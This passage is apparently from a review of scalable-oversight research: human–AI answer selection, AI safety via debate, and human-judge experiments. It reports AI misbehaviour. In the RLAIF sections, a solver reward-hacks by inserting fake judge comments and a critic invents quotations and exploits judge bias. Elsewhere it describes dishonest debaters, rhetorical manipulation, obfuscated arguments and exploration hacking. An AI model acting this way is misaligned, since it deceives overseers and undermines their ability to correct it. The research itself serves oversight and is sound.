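Unassisted people and Sonnet made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5% (the risk). A perfect rule for choosing between them would raise accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. On the items reserved for testing, choosing perfectly between Sonnet and people would have given 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for choosing perfectly between Sonnet and a second AI model, Gemini.

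A real rule captures only part of the opportunity and incurs part of the risk. A coin toss would get about half of each, giving 65.3 + 6.4 − 7.8, or about 64%, which is worse than always using Sonnet. To gain much, a rule has to capture most of the 12.7% opportunity and avoid most of the 15.5% risk.

The rules that Shi and colleagues tested could not do this reliably. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. On average, the result was 0.3 points below that of the humans or the AI alone, whichever was better, even though the researchers chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results. With all the test items pooled, the best of three rules for choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone.

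Confidence only roughly predicted whether an answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's was 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three people predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, at 64%.

People may be no more accurate than a model even when the model's answers are inconsistent. The researchers looked at items on which Sonnet gave the same answer no more than three times out of five. When Sonnet and people disagreed on cultural knowledge, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times. On reasoning puzzles, people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times. Giving people every item on which the model is inconsistent would therefore improve accuracy on the cultural questions but reduce it on the puzzles.

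The opposite problem arose in the safety and deception tasks, where models were often consistently wrong. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times, a rule based on agreement kept that answer, which blocked 39 available human corrections on unsafe robot tasks alone. Across the robot, lie-detection and sabotage tasks, the agreement rule and two versions of a rule based on the question's content all missed the same 59% or so of the available corrections, compared with 3–4% on the other five datasets.

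Jain and colleagues had more success because they worked on a single task, where people's accuracy fell less than the AI's when the AI was unsure. A developer cannot assume this will be true of another task. Assistance can make it even harder to choose between a person's answer and the AI's. People who answered Gemini's smaller questions became more confident, so a rule based on confidence chose their answers more often, even though they had become less able to correct the model.

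### Which design choices the evidence favours

These mixed results fit a much larger literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI help generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creating content. Oversight mostly involves decisions, and the AI is increasingly the better performer.

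Selected quotations without a verdict are a sensible first choice for judges new to a task. The case against showing an explanation and verdict together is stronger than the case for quotations, because the combination made people perform worse when the AI was wrong and did not reliably help overall. If the assistant has to discuss possible answers, giving arguments for and against each seems safer than recommending one. People may still follow the model's preference, as they did in the experiment with suggested answers.

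Shi and colleagues suggest asking judges for their own answer before showing them any advice. The developer can then keep that independent verdict, which could be valuable even if the judge later changes their mind. But asking first may not stop judges from relying too much on the advice. In the earlier study of online research by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers gave their own probabilities first and still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

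A developer can use the AI's confidence to divide the work if a trial on the same task shows that people do better on the unsure cases. People should also check a random sample of the confident ones. In the fact-checking experiment, about 7.6% of the confident verdicts were wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 15 errors. If experts checked the same sample, the developer could see how many of those errors the judges caught.

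## Testing debate with human judges

In the experiment with illegal posts, people were less likely to be misled by the AI's mistakes when they saw arguments for several laws than when they saw a single recommendation. Unlike a debate, however, the experiment included no rebuttals.

### How debate works

The method comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who gave it these rules:

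1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI told them the most useful true things.

The game is zero-sum, so one AI can gain only what the other loses. An AI that can find a flaw in its opponent's answer therefore gains by pointing it out. Whether this favours the truth depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, each AI's best strategy is to argue honestly for the true answer, because its opponent would expose anything else. They added that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question.

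Suppose a club's treasurer asks an AI bookkeeper to add up 1,024 receipts, and it answers £61,840. It has misread a receipt for £50 as £450, so the true total is £61,440. The treasurer has no time to add up the receipts again, but a second AI, the challenger, disputes the answer:

1. The bookkeeper has to give a subtotal for each half of the pile. It says £30,200 for receipts 1–512 and £31,640 for receipts 513–1,024, and the treasurer checks that these add up to £61,840.
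2. Because the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The challenger points to the second.
3. The bookkeeper splits those 512 receipts into two groups of 256, the challenger points to the group with the error, and they carry on in this way.
4. After ten splits, one receipt is left. The bookkeeper says it is for £450. The treasurer looks at it, sees £50 and rules for the challenger.

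The treasurer has checked ten additions and read one receipt. If the total had been right, the bookkeeper could have given true subtotals at every step, and the challenger would have lost when the treasurer read the receipt. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to determine how many primes there are below a very large number, with a judge who can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime.

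They also prove a general result in which the judge is a simple algorithm instead of a human. The algorithm must run in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays practical as questions get longer. Alone, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI gives it a solution to check, it can answer those in NP, such as whether a huge timetable without clashes exists. With two perfect debaters, it can answer everything in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the winner of a long board game under perfect play. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and no real AI debates perfectly.

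The treasurer's success depended on the challenger knowing which half was wrong, the receipt being genuine, and the treasurer reading it correctly. Any of these conditions may fail in a real dispute. The 2018 paper did not test them on people, because the judge in its one experiment was a program that recognises handwritten digits. Given only six pixels of an image, the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing AIs chose the pixels.

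### Two early studies with no benefit

The first tests on the QuALITY reading questions date from 2022, used only arguments written by people, and are now mostly of historical interest. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, they argued for either the right answer or a wrong one in up to 500 characters and attached one to three excerpts. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

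The judges were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Some could only skim the story, some also had the excerpts, and some had the excerpts and both arguments. Accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with excerpts, and 68–72% with excerpts and arguments, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. Of 91 judges who later filled in a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them because they were too misleading.

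Each writer had argued without replying to the other side, so the experiment left out most of what makes a debate. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), ten writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The 16 judges, who had done well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain.

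After reading the arguments and rebuttals, the judges were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7%. With only the story and excerpts, they were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%, but the difference was not significant. Encouraging them more strongly to abstain when unsure reduced wrong answers to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result, since reviewers gave the arguments and rebuttals average scores above 7 out of 10.

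### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but did not let the judge see the story. The 19 participants all worked for New York University, and 12 of them were undergraduates on its debate team. They took turns as judges and debaters. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop.

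Judges gave a probability for each answer, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued the debate

A judge who continues twice scores −0.25 if they end up 90% sure of the right answer and −3.42 if they end up 90% sure of the wrong one. The formula rewards judges for reporting what they believe, and the deduction keeps them from prolonging a debate until the debaters have quoted most of the story. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

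Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The researchers put the highest achievable score at about 92.5%, because some questions had doubtful answers. A rough calculation puts the benefit of debate between zero and 21 percentage points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the same few people judged many debates. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of debaters changed in the meantime.

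The judges' mistakes help to explain why an opponent was useful. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was hiding it. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater had left good evidence unused, which happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts. In a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other.

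When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. Consultancy did well partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. With only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, debate could still have a benefit of several percentage points that the experiment failed to detect.

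### Better AI debaters

Within months, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit with AI debaters. This study also hid the story from the judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model chose the one it rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A consultant could use 300 words, so that judges had the same amount to read. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only marked quotations.

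The researchers hired 30 judges and, after a training period, kept 21 based on how much they agreed with each other and how well they explained their decisions. Each of the 21 then judged 47 questions without learning whether they had been right.

Judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In earlier work, people who could read the whole story scored 89% on similar questions, so debate brought judges with no access to the story close to that level. After a debate, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

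Khan and colleagues also tested the central claim directly, using model judges. They made debaters more persuasive by using stronger models or choosing from more drafts. Judges' accuracy rose, because the added skill helped debaters arguing for the true answer more than those arguing for the false one. Among consultants, added skill helped the dishonest ones more, and accuracy fell. On these questions, lying to a judge seemed harder when an opponent could reply. But choosing the best of 16 drafts selects for persuasiveness much less strongly than training a model to win. The debaters had also already been through training that favours honesty, which may have made them unusually weak advocates for false answers.

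### Why the results disagree

| Debaters | Could judges read the story? | Exchange | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers (2022) | For 90 seconds | One argument each | 68–72% | 72–74%, story and excerpts |
| Freelance writers (2022) | For up to 5 minutes | Argument and rebuttal | 72% | 75%, story and excerpts |
| Mostly student debaters (2023) | No | 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
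| GPT-4 (2023) | No | 3.8 rounds on average | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | No | 3 rounds | 88% | 78%, consultancy |

The hidden story is probably the most important difference. Parrish's judges could search the text themselves and got about two-thirds of the questions right that way, so they could ignore the arguments. Judges without the story had only the arguments to rely on. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began by putting the chance of each answer between 45% and 55%. Debate has also helped people in experiments with no hidden text, but they were far less accurate than the judges in hidden-story experiments, with accuracy of only 57.6% in the study by Carro and colleagues, for example. The questions differed too much for a direct comparison, though, and none of these studies changed only the judges' access to the text.

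Debating skill explains why GPT-4 and the student debaters got different results under the same rules. It may also explain why GPT-4-Turbo succeeded where GPT-4 had not, although the two studies used different rules and judges. It doesn't explain the 2022 results well, because the writers were capable and had a financial incentive to persuade.

The evidence that more turns help is weaker still. Adding a rebuttal did not help Parrish's judges, and the model judges that Khan and colleagues tested with up to six rounds did best after one or two. Michael and colleagues suspect that the possibility of another round matters more than the number of rounds. The last speaker in a debate of fixed length can make a false claim that nobody will answer, whereas any claim might be challenged if the judge can always ask for another round. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies isolated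 the effect.

The studies in the table also differ in what they compared debate with. Parrish's comparison group saw the same excerpts as the debate group but not the arguments, so the experiments measured how much the arguments helped judges beyond the excerpts. The later studies compared debate with consultancy. That is an easier test, because debate could beat consultancy and still help judges no more than the excerpts alone.

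Much of debate's benefit may come from having two opponents select the evidence, and little from what they say about it. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates, it did much better when each side could only show quotations than when the debaters could also argue. It did worse with arguments and no quotations, because the dishonest debater could invent things freely. People in the 2022 study also did best with excerpts alone, as did the fact-checkers in the first experiments by Jain and colleagues. An experiment in which human judges can't read the story and see only each side's quotations would test this explanation, but neither Michael nor Khan included that condition.

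The successful experiments also relied on verified quotations, which serve the same purpose as the receipt in the treasurer's example. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Quotations would also help less when judges have the information they need but don't understand it.

### Judges who already hold a view

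*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19. People often have opinions to defend about public controversies, unlike the plot of a story they have never read. The researchers divided judges by their existing beliefs into a mainstream group and a sceptical one. After removing low-quality responses, they had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

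| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy (p < .01), and it was higher in both belief groups. Consultants who agreed with a judge tended to strengthen the judge's belief whether or not it was true, and judges often resisted consultants who disagreed with them. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident regardless of whether they were right. In debates, judges were more selective about when to change their minds.

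The debate group was already 1.8 points ahead at the start, so debate itself added closer to 8 points than 10. Participants judged an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies, which implies only about 50 people in one condition and 70 in the other. Someone who has read eight debates about the same disease may also use facts from earlier debates to judge later ones. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person one debate, and accuracy still rose.

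Both studies are encouraging, because a method that worked only for people without opinions would be of little use. But the debaters were models instructed to argue a side, and they had not learned from thousands of earlier debates which of a judge's beliefs were easiest to exploit.

### Rhetoric that wins without better evidence

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026) gave one debater a deliberate rhetorical advantage. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both drew on the same story and had instructions not to invent facts. Each debater described the case, argued and then gave a rebuttal, making six turns in all. The judges had not read the story.

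The researchers wrote one ordinary debate per story. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a tendency to be impressed by length or technical language, to overlook bad logic, or to cling to a first impression. The rewritten side was sometimes the AI that was right and sometimes the one that was wrong, and the opponent's words stayed the same. This produced 64 altered debates, or 68 including the originals.

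Each of 369 people from Prolific judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit. The rhetoric raised a debater's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002), for example from 50% to about 59%. The effect didn't depend on which side was right, so a developer who rewarded debaters for winning would sometimes have rewarded them for style.

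The researchers kept an altered debate only if it swung at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none the other way, and they regenerated the rest. The measured effect is therefore probably larger than a random piece of slanted rhetoric would have. But training an AI would also select for rhetoric that works, so the selected debates may be more relevant to oversight.

The experiment used only four stories, so it is also unclear how far the result extends. The analysis treated participants as independent and did not account for differences between stories, so the interval reflects uncertainty about other people more than about other mysteries or other subjects. None of the four techniques had a significant effect when tested alone. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports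 the claim that such rhetoric as a whole sways judges, but it can't show which technique sways them most.

Liu and colleagues report that speaking order also had a large effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They treat this as evidence that people favour the first speaker. But the same side always spoke first in any one story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. The culprit may have been easier to spot in the two stories where the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first.

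Those two figures also imply that judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing. The experiment had no consultancy or unaided group, so it doesn't show whether debate helped them. The low accuracy does suggest that the arguments often didn't settle the question, which would give judges more reason to go by style. Rhetoric might have swayed judges less in the hidden-story experiments, because a genuine quotation often decided the question.

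Noticing the rhetoric may help protect judges from it. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist covering evidence, logic and replies to objections, but have not tested one.

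They had also told the AIs which techniques to use, so they could not say whether debaters would discover them on their own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they might. A model trained to criticise solutions in debates judged by a weaker model soon won almost every debate by writing more, until the researchers limited its length. People may be less easily swayed by length than the model judge was.

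### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

OpenAI's early debates between people revealed a problem that even an unbiased judge would struggle with. Michael and colleagues describe those experiments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020. Most of the questions were simple physics questions with counterintuitive answers. The dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

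It defeats the procedure that saved the treasurer, which worked because the challenger always knew which half of the pile contained the error. Suppose instead that an AI offers a 200-step calculation showing that a bridge can carry a heavy crane. An honest opponent has seen similar bridges fail under such loads and is sure the conclusion is wrong, but doesn't know which step contains the mistake. If the opponent picks a step at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1 in 200. Otherwise the judge checks a correct step and rules for the dishonest AI.

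If the judge distrusted every long argument that an opponent rejects, a dishonest opponent could defeat true conclusions that need long arguments just by claiming that there was a mistake somewhere. This problem challenges the central claim, because the lie in this example is easy to produce and may be impossible to refute in the time available.

Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates. Reviewers judged that a confusing debate had contributed to only 4% of the wrong verdicts. This result is reassuring for questions that a few lines of a story can settle, but it is weak evidence about mathematics or engineering. The OpenAI debates used harder puzzles and had no verified quotations, and the judges could not ask questions. Michael and colleagues also point out that judges can report low confidence when an argument is too tangled to follow. The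 debate then fails to answer the question but doesn't mislead anyone.

A more ambitious reply is prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Carro and colleagues list it among the theoretical work on debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to identify which one is false. The prover can object that an estimate is too low or too high, and the two repeat the process on a smaller claim until they reach one the judge can decide.

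This removes the advantage of hiding a mistake. In the bridge example, the estimator can call every step 99% likely and still doubt the conclusion, because so many steps have to be right at once. To win, the prover would have to show that particular estimates were wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

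The main assumption is stability, which requires that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its independent steps to hold. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, that falls to 37%. Nobody can judge a single step finely enough to tell those cases apart, so an honest prover with only this argument could lose even when its answer is true. An argument with three independent lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough, is much more stable. If each line is 90% likely to hold, the conclusion is 99.9% likely, and lowering each to 85% still leaves it at 99.7%. The guarantee covers true answers that have a stable argument, and nobody knows how many of the important ones do.

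The proof also assumes that the judge decides the smallest claims correctly. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a dishonest debater could win if judges make systematic errors. For example, a treasurer who regularly mistakes a 1 for a 7 could still misjudge a dispute that has been narrowed to one receipt.

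## From experimental results to training and safety claims

The judges' verdicts had no effect on the model in the experiments described so far, but in training every batch of verdicts changes the model, and the faults that judges miss are the most likely to remain. A method that passes a test with human judges before training can therefore fail afterwards, so developers have to repeat the test on outputs of the trained model.

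### Testing the judges again after training

Suppose the hospital trains its summary-writing model on the verdicts of non-clinicians who have critiques to help them. The table gives two possible results, per 1,000 summaries:

| | Faulty summaries | Caught by judges | Missed by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 |
| After training, good result | 30 | 15 (50%) | 15 |
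| After training, bad result | 90 | 45 (50%) | 45 |

The judges' detection rate falls to 50% in both cases, because training removes the easy faults first. The hospital can tell the cases apart only by the number of faulty summaries the judges miss, which falls from 20 to 15 in the good case and rises to 45 in the bad one. Approval rates would not reveal the difference, because they rise in both cases. If the judges raise no false alarms, the rate goes from 92% to 98.5% in the good case and to 95.5% in the bad one.

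To get the numbers in the last column, clinicians have to check summaries that the judges approved. The hospital could run the second test like this:

1. Save copies of the model at intervals during training.
2. Mix summaries from the saved copies with summaries from the original model, without telling the judges which is which.
3. Recruit new judges and give them the help that real judges would have by then. If the critic has also been trained, they should get the trained critic.
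4. Have clinicians look for faults from scratch, since training may have produced kinds of omission that the first answer key did not cover.

The original model's summaries act as a control. If the new judges also do worse on those, the judges have changed and the model may not be the cause. If the judges miss more faults only in the later copies' summaries, the hospital can go back to an earlier copy.

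### A training experiment with a model judge

In a study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tracked a judge's reliability throughout training. The judge was a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and was not itself updated. Training a model on another model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

The model in training, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The comparison condition had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution.

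The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except that they trained one model directly on them to estimate the best result they could expect. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that but soon did better than the judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
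| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The solver learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

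With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy comes from only four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

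Some simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to judge one. In preliminary experiments, a critic that was not trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic. If the same is true with human judges, an experiment with a fixed critic may be weak evidence of how well the critic would protect them during training.

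### Why the critiques needed a word limit

The critic received more reward whenever the judge voted against the solver, even if the solution was correct, so training reinforced the long critiques that swayed the judge. A critic that wins almost every time also ruins the solver's training, because the solver then gets the same low reward for right and wrong answers.

The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the two roles in balance but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers impose a restriction like this.

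The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but this instruction did not remove the need for a limit. The critic often followed it early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and would quibble over matters such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the weaker judge's disadvantage.

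In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for being right. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent, so a better critic might not have led to better verdicts.

### A less encouraging result

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose here too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors.

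Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in Wells and colleagues' study could already solve most of the easier problems, and that the judge could already assess most of the solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how long the model could reason. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but the studies also used different models and trained them differently, so the cause is unclear.

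In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) picked the best of several outputs instead of training the debaters. Where this caused overfitting to the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced it. But improving both sides worked no better than improving the solver against a fixed critic, which seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding. A fixed critic may be good enough under this milder optimization but not under long training.

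None of these studies shows what would happen with human judges. A person would probably notice a solution that claimed to contain the judge's own verdict, but might be fooled by something a model would ignore. During training, people may also learn to recognise a trick, or get bored and stop reading. The judge and solver in the DeepMind study had similar designs and training, so their weaknesses may differ from those of a person facing an unfamiliar system. Every problem also had a definite answer, and persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to resist on questions without one.

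### How human error rates enter a guarantee

Some researchers want a mathematical limit on how often a false claim can get past a judge, whatever the AI does. They build on interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weaker one that asks questions and checks the replies. In the standard theory, the weaker party never makes a mistake, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts a fallible person in that role.

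Their main example is an AI that claims to have written a conference schedule with no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement that the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it against the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. Accepting it takes several passed checks, and the strength of each depends on two numbers:

chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

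Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. If q is 50% and c is 90%, a false claim passes one check at most 55% of the time. It passes all six of six checks at most 2.8% of the time, so six are enough to keep false acceptances below 5%.

Each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the AI supplies usable information 99% of the time, a true claim is only guaranteed to pass all six checks at least 50% of the time. Raising c to 98% cuts the number of checks to five and raises this guaranteed minimum to 86%. Making each check easier to do correctly therefore helps reduce both kinds of mistake.

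The method can also require far more checks than anyone would do. If a schedule has 100 requirements and breaks only one, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passed checks to meet the 5% target.

Human experiments could help establish c, but an average success rate is not enough, because the limit has to hold in every situation the AI could create, including one where it presents accurate records in a confusing layout. Zhang and colleagues say the human rates are still unmeasured, and they use illustrative values.

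Their simulations with models suggest how much such rates could vary. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers, without following the prescribed checks. On one set of difficult science questions, it accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones. On a harder set, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. A developer who measured the error rate only on the first set would have badly underestimated it on the second.

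### Five checks that miss the same fault

An average error rate can also mislead when a developer combines several checks. Suppose five people check the same output, and each misses 30% of faults.

| Which faults people miss | Faults missed by all five |
|---|---|
| Each person's misses are independent | 0.24% |
| Everyone misses the same 20% of faults, and each person independently misses 12.5% of the rest | 20% |
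| Everyone misses the same 30% of faults | 30% |

The first figure is 0.3 multiplied by itself five times. In the second row, extra checkers soon find nearly all the faults that people are able to notice, but a fifth of all faults remain undetected however many people check. Each person's error rate is 30% in every row, so testing people individually cannot distinguish these cases.

Zhang and colleagues require the limit on each check to hold whatever happened in earlier checks. They do not assume that the checks are independent, but this requirement is just as demanding here. In the second row, the fifth person will almost certainly miss a fault that the first four missed, so the 30% average cannot be the limit.

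An experimenter can measure the overlap by giving the same faults to pairs of judges. Among the faults that the first judge misses, the second should also miss about 30% in the first row, 71% in the second and 100% in the third. If the overlap is large, the developer needs a different kind of check rather than more judges, such as comparing the output with a database.

### Arguments that survive human error

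Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks whether a debate can be made safe when human judges are systematically wrong about some questions and nobody knows which. He assumes that they are wrong on at most a small share, ε, of the questions in some collection. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, argues against it. An extra rule lets Bob replace the human's answer to a question with his own, provided that he would do so on at most a share ε of the collection.

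If the collection has 10,000 questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule 100 answers, so he will defeat any argument that depends on a single human judgement, even a correct one. Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any 100 answers. This result assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and Irving is less sure what happens with realistic ones.

The rule may be too strict. A reader of the post pointed out that only a tiny fraction of all possible questions are relevant to any one claim, so Bob might be able to overrule the answers to all of them. Alice would then lose even when her claim was true, unless she could prove it without human help.

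Judges' error rate also depends on which questions they are asked. People might be wrong about only 100 of 10,000 everyday questions, but trained debaters could learn to ask almost only about those 100. Judges would then be wrong nearly every time, even though the 1% error rate on everyday questions was correct. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask people. A human experiment should therefore use those questions, which is another reason to test judges after the debaters are trained.

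Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers to compare with. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it bases the safety margin on the largest ε at which the method is still useful, not on how often people are wrong.

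Irving's proposal responds to a weakness in a debate-based safety case that Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A case based on debate has to show that a model trained to win debates will be honest, but it may not be if judges make systematic errors that a debater can exploit.

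Another danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training, so that training cannot reward or correct it. According to *Can we trust the judge*, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding one debater fixed while training the other to expose flaws that a human judge might miss. The post proposes adding known human biases to this training.

Human experiments could supply some of the evidence for a safety case, including how often judges are wrong about the questions that trained debaters ask. AISI also wants researchers to test whether small changes to an oversight method's inputs can greatly change its results when people take part. Prover-estimator debate, for example, is guaranteed to work only if small changes to its inputs don't have large effects.

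### Undetected errors in AI-run safety research

Developers may also use AI systems to research whether the next AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A safety assessment depends on judgements that have no clear test and that people often get wrong, such as how much a result in an artificial experiment says about real use.
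2. AI systems trained on people's judgements will make errors in this work that reviewers tend to miss.
3. Even sound results can add up to a false conclusion if they share an assumption that is wrong.
4. Researchers in most fields discover their mistakes eventually, but here the discovery might come only after a dangerous system was in use.

The third step has the same problem as the five checks. Ten papers might each give evidence that the next model has no hidden aims. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, their combined evidence is weaker than it looks, because one mistake in that theory could undermine them all.

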